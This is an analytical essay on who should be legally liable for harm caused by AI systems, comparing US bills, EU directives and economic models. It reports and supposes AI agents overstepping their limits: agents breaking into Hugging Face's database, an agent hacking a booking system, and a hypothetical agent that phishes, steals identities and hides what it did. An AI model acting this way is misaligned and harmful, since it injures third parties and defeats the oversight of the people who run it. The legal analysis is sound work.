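Tran's criticism is more useful because it concerns how to separate faults in a product's design from misconduct by its users. California's SB 243 requires the operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. This is a design duty, so an operator without a protocol breaches it whatever its users do. A law that required a developer to keep monitoring users and adapt its safeguards would be easier to attack as a penalty for what users do. States might therefore write only narrow, specific duties. Buterin might welcome this, since continuous monitoring is among the things he fears most.

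### The turn to existing law in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower or more careful development with the government's help. Sacks, who chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered that they were free to slow down on their own. He told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption and an approval process that would supersede product liability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

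Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same position, refusing to give the laboratories a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the July incident in which the company's agents broke into the database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

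Most of this fits the March framework, although it sounds like a reversal. The misuse clause protects developers from a third party's unlawful conduct, and there was no third party when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. The framework also kept general laws in force against developers, and Bessent and Sacks now invoke those laws. Their opposition to new regulators did not change either. In March the White House opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and in September Sacks opposed an approval process.

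The administration's emphasis did shift. The March document warned Congress against "open-ended liability", though in a passage about children, whereas Bessent's sentence to Congress makes no exception for misuse. Read literally, his sentence would make a developer pay for a robbery that a thief committed with its model, which would contradict the March clause. He was more likely thinking of rogue agents, and of companies that warn of catastrophe while asking for protection from lawsuits. If a criminal exploited a model's weak safeguards, the administration would have to choose between the two positions.

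Relying on existing law also assumes that it covers these cases. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The main American hacking law requires intent, which would be hard to prove against anyone in such a case. Stanciuc reports a warning from Weil, a law professor, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and leave nobody legally responsible. Civil claims such as negligence might still work, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who must pay or how careful a company must be.

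In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees with Bessent and Sacks that AI companies should pay for harm, but rejects their conclusion, pointing out that aviation has both liability and regulation. This fits Shavell's finding that the two together usually work better than either alone.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, addressed liability in a letter to the Washington Post on 5 October, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?* (Londono, 2026). Its wider position that autumn was largely about who should write the rules. Four days later, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that a federal AI framework must override state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) called for light-touch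 regulation that does not sacrifice innovation. A single federal statute would be simpler for developers, but if it overrode state tort claims without replacing them, injured people would lose their main route to compensation.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some legislators have proposed shielding developers from liability only if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 12 June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. The shield covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

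To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish two documents before deployment. One is a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The other is the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that steer the product's behaviour. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about known failures. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it misses an update, it loses immunity for later harm that the missed update causes. The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

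The bill's definition of "developer" includes any company that sells an AI product under its own brand, so it would protect many deployers too. Senator Cynthia Lummis' office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill does not create "blanket immunity", because the professional would remain responsible. User liability works best for professionals such as doctors, who are trained to check an AI's answers and can usually pay damages. But if the AI misreads a scan in a way that no careful doctor would catch, the patient could go uncompensated, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

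The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, proposed a much broader trade that would have shielded developers from claims over "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also involve either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

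A developer would keep the shield if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access for testing. It could skip both documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

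These terms fit the case for a shield poorly. The second kind of critical harm can happen without anyone misusing a model, so the bill would have protected developers from liability for what their own models do. It would not have protected a small company whose models fall below both thresholds, although supporters of a shield say they worry about small companies. A merely careless developer would have owed damages for a $10 million explosion but not for a catastrophe that qualified as a critical harm.

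OpenAI backed the bill, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. It never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted a law that requires annual outside audits and provides for civil penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that law, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper.

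### What a shield does to safeguards

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a rich developer's model to make a weapon that does $2 billion of harm. A $5 million filter would halve that chance, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A developer that would be liable in negligence has a good reason to buy the filter. A fully shielded developer would pay $5 million for it and save nothing in damages.

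Supporters of a shield can answer that developers have reasons besides liability to make their models safe. A company whose model helped to kill people would lose customers, and companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests before courts had settled what developers might owe. This is evidence that other motives matter, but those companies also faced the threat of lawsuits, and nobody knows how much they would have spent on safety without it.

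A conditional shield gives a developer reason to meet the conditions but little reason to do more. SB 3444 would have required the developer to describe its protections against foreseeable critical harms, but it set no minimum standard for them. A developer that never promised the filter in its protocol could have left it out and kept its immunity, unless a court found that choice reckless. Regulation could require the filter directly. The March framework would leave that task to existing federal agencies and industry-led standards, while barring the states from regulating AI development.

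## The case for making deployers liable

If the law shields the developer, the bakery's injured staff can still sue the warehouse and the software firm that sold it the assistant. The software firm could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because it chose the setting in which the model works and could easily find out which customers store ammonia. It also profits from every warehouse it signs up and probably has more money than an individual user, although a start-up may not have $10 million.

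Decentralists also like making deployers liable because there are many of them. A customer turned away by one firm can try another, but if a handful of developers applied the same rule, they could exclude someone almost completely. This advantage shrinks where developers sell directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the biggest deployers are then the developers themselves.

The security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent is legally the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that pays people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes. If using software removed that liability, the company would have a reason to replace the writers even if the software was worse. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal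 entity, responsible for its own actions, and it lost.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities." Google both developed and deployed the AI, so the court didn't have to choose between developer and deployer liability. But the words Schneier quotes are about running a business, not training a model, so a search company that rented its model from someone else might well have been liable too.

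The ruling could be expensive if it stands. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and calculates that with 5 trillion Google searches a year, 16,000 summaries are wrong every second. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower, and most errors harm nobody. Still, Google can't hire enough people to check every summary.

### The liability matrix

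In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) would make deployers liable for some harms and developers for others, depending on what went wrong with the system's data. They distinguish systems that are deployed once from those that keep learning after release. They also distinguish exogenous problems, which arise independently of what the provider and users do, from endogenous ones, which come from people's behaviour, such as attempts to trick the system.

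| Source of the problem | Deployed once | Deployed continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer | Developer |
| Endogenous | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a parking garage. If the country changes the layout of its plates, the developer should issue an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage should bear the loss, because guarding the entrance is its job.

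A chatbot built on a large language model, such as Microsoft's Bing, is deployed continuously. The developer should be liable if the chatbot performs badly in a language with little training text. If attackers feed it biased data, the developer and the deployer should both be liable, because each could have designed its part of the system to resist the attack.

The matrix works well for the garage, but the warehouse is harder to classify. Perhaps the model had too little data about ammonia to infer what the fans were for. That looks exogenous, so the developer would pay, even though the deployer was the cheapest avoider, since a $20,000 lock could have prevented the explosion. If the model had all the right data and pursued the wrong goal, it's unclear where the case belongs in the matrix.

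For open-source models, Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability first on the deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose. This is close to Buterin's tax on control.

### Europe's route from operators to manufacturers

European legislators first sought to make the people who run AI systems liable. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the European Commission to propose a law making the "operator" of an AI system liable, and included a draft. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution compared the operator to a car owner, since both control a risk to other people, and added that the operator is often the first party a victim can find.

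The draft recognised two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the warehouse, has some control over the system's risks and also benefits from its operation. A backend operator, such as the software firm, continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. Each would be liable to the victim for the full damages, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

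For high-risk systems on an official list, the draft made operators strictly liable and required them to have insurance. But it capped compensation for one accident at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and economic loss, however many victims there were. If the warehouse assistant had been on the list, most of the $10 million of harm would have gone uncompensated. For other systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault unless it could prove that it had taken care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates.

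An operator that had paid the victim in full could seek reimbursement from the producer of a defective system. Users and deployers therefore paid first, and the developer paid only if they claimed the money back.

In 2022 the Commission proposed two laws instead. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. As Kretschmer and colleagues describe it, injured people could have demanded evidence from the provider of a high-risk system, and courts would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the harmful output. In EU law, a provider can be the company that trained the model or one that built a product with it. The directive would have moved more of the burden towards the companies that make AI systems, although the victim would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

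The other proposal became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and it doesn't require the victim to prove fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

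Under the directive, the software firm is liable as the manufacturer of a defective assistant. If the model was a defective component, the developer is liable too, and the victim can recover full compensation from either company. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A court that blamed the explosion on the missing lock would probably make only the software firm pay.

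A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market. (The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes a similar approach to deployers that modify a system.) The warehouse only used the assistant, so it isn't liable under the directive, though the staff could still sue it for negligence under national law. Compared with the 2020 plan, the directive shifts liability from those who run AI systems to those who make them, and deployers remain liable mainly because EU law treats many of them as manufacturers.

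Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for some losses. The bakery's staff could claim for their injuries, but the bakery couldn't claim for damage to its ovens. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. When a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the developers, is liable for the software's defects. This protects volunteers who publish a model, and decentralists should welcome it. But a small firm that builds on their model has to pay the whole cost of the model's defects. The exemption doesn't cover software supplied for a price or, in most cases, in exchange for personal data. It is less clear whether it covers a large company that gives away a model to attract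 customers to its paid services.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, exposed another gap in the directive. It covers products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, which probably excludes a model still in internal testing. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI anyway, because companies can't claim under it.

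In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for AI liability rules. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, said such incidents pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators question and fine AI companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim. Deployer liability wouldn't close this gap either, since OpenAI had no separate deployer in July.

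### Colorado divides the fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with discrimination, one of the harms that the European directive leaves out. It covers software that influences decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. When such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court must divide the fault between "developers" and "deployers" according to how much each was to blame.

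Under Colorado's law, the "deployer" is the employer or landlord that uses the tool, and the "developer" includes the firm that sells it, so they correspond to the warehouse and the software firm. The law generally doesn't cover the company that trained the underlying model unless that company intended or marketed the model for such decisions.

Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 after a hiring tool rejects her unlawfully, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the vendor. The employer owes $70,000 and the vendor owes $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the vendor's $30,000, because the new law doesn't create joint and several liability where Colorado law doesn't already provide it.

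The vendor pays only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. An employer that used a scheduling program to rank applicants would pay the damages itself. In return, vendors must tell customers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and known harmful uses, and explain how to monitor it.

The Colorado law replaced a stricter one from 2024. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new liability provisions may lead companies to carry out the same checks voluntarily. Deterrence theory predicts this, but there are no cases yet to test it.

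### Paying for a model that somebody else controls

A deployer that rents a model usually can't inspect its weights or retrain it. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that the last business in the chain may have neither the knowledge nor the power to correct a fault. If a search tool keeps repeating a libel, the firm that runs it may have to wait for the developer to fix the model.

The deployer still has plenty of control over what surrounds the model. It can add a lock or a filter, restrict what the tool does, switch suppliers, or decide the product isn't ready. Under negligence, a court should require no more than such steps. The Parliament's 2020 draft explicitly accounted for operators who know little about a system's algorithms and data.

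The objection is more serious under strict liability, where the deployer pays for harm even if it had no way to find the flaw that caused it. Shops that sell defective water heaters can be in the same position, and they try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A deployer could do the same, but it would have to prove that a model it can't examine was flawed.

### Contracts that move the loss

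Developers and deployers can shift the cost of harm between them by contract. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) see little difficulty in this, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate. They give the example of Microsoft, which built Bing's chatbot on an OpenAI model.

Microsoft can negotiate with OpenAI, but a start-up with three employees has to accept the standard terms. If those terms require the start-up to reimburse the developer for every claim, a law that makes both companies liable leaves the start-up paying for both until it goes bankrupt. Being reimbursed gives the developer less reason to improve the model.

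The European directive prevents contracts from limiting the victim's claim, but it mostly leaves the companies to settle the cost between themselves. It lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company whose software it uses. This helps small suppliers, but in AI a start-up is often the customer of a much larger supplier, so the provision does little for it.

Colorado goes further by voiding, in discrimination cases, clauses that make one company cover the damages for another's own conduct. It makes an exception for a vendor that supplied the required information and whose customer then used the tool for something the vendor never intended. Kretschmer and colleagues want a similar limit for continuously deployed AI systems. Developers and deployers would share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and developers couldn't pass that duty to companies further down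 the supply chain.

A developer can still raise its prices to cover the damages it expects to pay. That seems much less harmful than an indemnity, because it spreads the cost over all the developer's customers instead of ruining the one that has the accident.

### When a rule for deployers makes developers careless

Making only deployers responsible could also lead developers to spend less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of minimum safety standards. The model doesn't cover liability, but the same mechanism could matter there too.

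In the simplest version, a developer first brings a product to safety level s₀. A deployer then raises it to s₁. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions they have agreed beforehand. Their profits are

Developer: δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

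Laufer and colleagues give an example in which r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the regulator requires deployers to reach a safety level of 0.49. In the table, the companies are always assumed to split the revenue equally. The last row uses another of Laufer and colleagues' examples, in which the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
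|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer does some safety work because the deployer wouldn't make up for it if the developer did none, and a less safe product would earn less. Once a rule requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can leave all the safety work to the deployer. The final product is then slightly less safe than without the rule, and the deployer loses nearly all its profit.

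With an equal split, this happens for any standard between 0.375 and 0.5, so safety can fall by about a quarter at worst. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for deployers will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. A standard can't backfire if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached without it. When both companies face a suitable standard, both can earn more, because each can rely on the other to meet its standard.

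The model leaves out competition between developers and assumes that customers pay more for every improvement in safety. Real customers may not notice the improvement, and a developer that did no safety work might lose its deployers to a rival. The result is a reason to worry that weak rules applying only to deployers might backfire, but it can't show how often they would.

Under negligence, deployer liability works like a minimum standard. If courts expect every deployer to fit a lock, the developer may spend less on teaching its model to leave safety equipment alone. Under strict liability, the deployer also bears the $20,000 of risk that remains with the lock fitted. It would pay up to that much more for a model that removed the risk, and the developer could profit from building one. But this works only if the deployer can tell which model is safer, and it can't look inside any of them.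 A developer that had to pay damages would have a reason to make its model safer even if its customers couldn't tell the difference.

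## The case for making developers liable

The developer is often the only company that can tell which version of a model is safer, because it trained the model, ran the tests and knows which results were bad. It can also fix a fault for every customer at once. Suppose the warehouse assistant switched off the fans because the underlying model shuts down any machine that seems idle. Every firm that builds on the model could add its own safeguard, or the developer could retrain the model once. Only the developer can decide when a model is ready for release, and it can usually pay more in damages than its customers can.

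Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility. She added that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

### Why Weil wants strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to negligence because courts apply it narrowly. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. He gives the example of a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model. Somebody then tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards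 and uses it for a huge internet scam. The developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

A negligence inquiry can be too narrow to cover the timing of a release. Suppose a developer has taken every established precaution, and its new model still has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of harm. Waiting six months for better safety techniques would lower the chance to 0.2%, preventing $4 million of expected harm, but the company would lose $3 million in profit. Under negligence, it may well release the model now, because a court would probably not treat the release itself as careless. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million in damages if it releases now and to lose $4 million if it waits ($3 million in profit and $1 million in damages), so it waits.

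Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) makes a similar proposal because AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do.

He also argues that liability works well even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on an estimate of the risk before it can write a sensible rule, whereas a liable company pays only if the harm happens. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated should therefore expect strict liability to cost it little. However, a developer that is wrongly optimistic will take too little care, at least until it loses its first large case.

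His other main argument is that bystanders such as the bakery's staff, unlike customers, can't take their business elsewhere. Without liability, the companies would keep the profits from the assistant while the staff suffered much of the harm.

Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that is narrower than strict liability for everything a model does. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user couldn't have detected this with reasonable care, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would require the victims to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have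 foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a human who behaved the same way, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

### What courts might do without a new law

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would instead have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practices are. A legislature could still pass strict liability. Calo also believes negligence liability can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

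Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, proposes a compromise that judges could adopt themselves. A victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or if it clearly fell short of the safety that people legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. Lior similarly argues that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software.

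Under this rule, the phishing agent's victims would get their case to a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. Under the Rhode Island bill, being careful would not be a defence. Ramakrishnan would also let people sue for economic and emotional injury when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a human did it. This would help people whose savings or identities are stolen, since negligence law often leaves those losses uncompensated.

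### Kolt's two criteria

Kolt treats the question of whom to hold liable as an example of the "many hands problem", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result. If liability fell on the most blameworthy party, everyone involved with an AI agent could blame the agent's autonomy. The traditional law of agency, which governs when people must pay for what their representatives do, could make this worse because it links liability to control, so a company might escape liability by failing to control its agent.

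Kolt proposes asking how able each party was to prevent the harm and what resources, technical or financial, it has to remedy that harm. Evidence that a party could have prevented the harm would include access to safety test results and the power to change how the agent is designed or operated.

The ability to prevent harm is close to Calabresi's test of the cheapest cost avoider, but a party's wealth is not. Making a rich company pay for harm it couldn't have prevented compensates the victim but doesn't make the next accident less likely. The two criteria can also point to different defendants. In the warehouse case, the software firm could easily have fitted the lock, but the developer has far more money, and Kolt doesn't explain how a court should weigh the two. His criteria best support developer liability when the fault lies in the model itself, because the developer can then both repair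 it and pay for the harm.

The law of agency limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers defining foreseeability broadly to address this problem. Without such a change, a developer could use its own ignorance of what the agent would do as a defence.

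Kolt also warns about holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might then refuse to build medical or industrial agents and leave that work to smaller firms, whose products could be less safe. A higher standard does seem fair, though, since people expect more from a specialist.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal for developer liability on 30 September 2025. Hawley's office quotes him in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) comparing AI to a defective toy car. Parents can sue the maker if the toy injures their child, and he asks why AI should be any different.

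The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims sue a developer in federal court on four grounds:

- The developer took too little care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- The system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, including to someone who misused it in a foreseeable way.

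On every ground, the victim must show that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm. On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it took "all possible care".

To prove a careless design, the victim must normally identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. The bill waives this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. The bill never defines a "defective condition", so what the victim must prove under strict liability is less clear. If courts required a safer alternative design there too, the trial would largely be about what the developer should have done, much as it is under negligence.

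The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't argue that a surprising ability wasn't part of its product. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The bill has no exemption for open weights.

### When a deployer answers instead

The bill defines both terms broadly. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates one, even privately. In the bakery case, the company that trained the model and the software firm that built the assistant could both be developers, and the warehouse would be a deployer.

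A deployer is liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it deliberately misuses it and the misuse causes the harm. The warehouse did neither, since it used the assistant as intended. A thief who used a flaw-finding model to rob a hospital would be liable for misuse, but the hospital could also sue the developer if the misuse was foreseeable and the model was defective. The White House's March framework might prevent that claim.

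Otherwise the deployer pays only if the developer can't. A court must release the deployer from the case, on request, if the developer is a party to it, falls under the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This reverses the order in the European Parliament's 2020 draft, under which the operator would have paid first.

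Under the bill, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. But a change only counts as substantial if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Any developer that publishes an open-weight model can anticipate that volunteers will remove its refusals. Read literally, the bill could therefore leave the developer liable for harm caused by a copy whose safeguards a stranger had removed. That goes further than Buterin's tax on control.

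### Contracts and foreign developers

The bill would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm, and would make such clauses unenforceable. The same rule covers the terms and conditions that users accept, which matters a great deal to someone harmed by a chatbot after clicking "agree". It makes little difference to the bakery's staff, who never accepted any terms.

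It is less clear whether the rule would protect the three-person start-up whose supplier demands reimbursement for every claim. The developer might argue that the reimbursement clause limits nobody's rights, because the victim could still sue the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, addresses this more directly. According to the institute's summary, it would void any business contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto others, and would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

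The AI LEAD Act requires a foreign developer to appoint an agent who lives permanently in the United States before it offers a system there. Victims can serve court papers on the agent, and the Attorney General keeps a public list of agents. If a developer appoints no agent, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop it from deploying its systems in the country.

An injunction won't remove a published model from the computers that already hold it. Weil points out that victims may also struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. The deployer might then have to pay instead. An American start-up, for example, could have to pay for defects in the foreign open-weight model it built on.

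The bill sets a minimum standard, and states could pass stronger protections. It had not become law by autumn 2026 and, like the RISE Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would also move federal law towards product liability for developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

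### Two proposals from October 2026

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, a step short of introducing a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties, the bystanders at the centre of Weil's argument, to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the act as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. A week earlier, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

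New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would open chatbots to product liability claims and make their providers strictly liable. Legislators introduced it on 5 October, and on 19 October a committee reported it favourably and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. A "provider" may be a deployer that rents its model from somebody else, so the bill would apply to developers mainly when they run chatbots themselves.

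The bill also includes data privacy requirements, and its supporters trace it to a model law that three advocacy groups wrote. That model, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant and would restrict the use of personal data from outside a conversation to shape the chatbot's answers. This matters to decentralists, who fear that liable companies will spy on their customers. The same law can make companies liable and limit what they do with personal data, although a company facing lawsuits would still have reasons to collect as much as the law allowed.

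### When the user is the victim

Courts have so far dealt mostly with chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court let a product liability claim go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The 2025 decision treated the app as a product only for alleged defects in the app itself, not for the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a court assumes the family's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

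More suits followed, including *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, another against Character.AI in September and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* in November. By autumn 2026, Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy and OpenAI faced a dozen suits over wrongful death, mental distress and what plaintiffs called a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem.

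State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press. A claim that a company misled the public doesn't depend on whether software is a product, which may make it easier to bring. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, though that doesn't mean they will sue.

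User liability offers no remedy when the user has died, because the family would have to sue the estate of its own child. It wouldn't deter anyone either, since the user already suffers the whole harm. Buterin's rule was meant for people who use AI to hurt others, so these cases don't refute it, but they show it can't be the only rule.

They also fit Weil's argument less well than they seem to. He thinks market pressure gives users some protection. Adults choosing office software can compare products, but a teenager in a mental health crisis won't respond to a bad chatbot by switching to a safer one.

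### Whether liability stops useful products

Weil replies to critics who fear that liability will hold back innovation that a valuable product can earn enough to cover the harm it does. If customers gain more from a new model than it costs in damages, they will pay a higher price and the developer will still release it. This assumes that customers receive nearly all the benefit. In the earlier example, waiting six months prevented $4 million of expected harm and cost the developer $3 million. If the earlier release were also worth more than $1 million to people who never pay the developer, the delay would do more harm than good.

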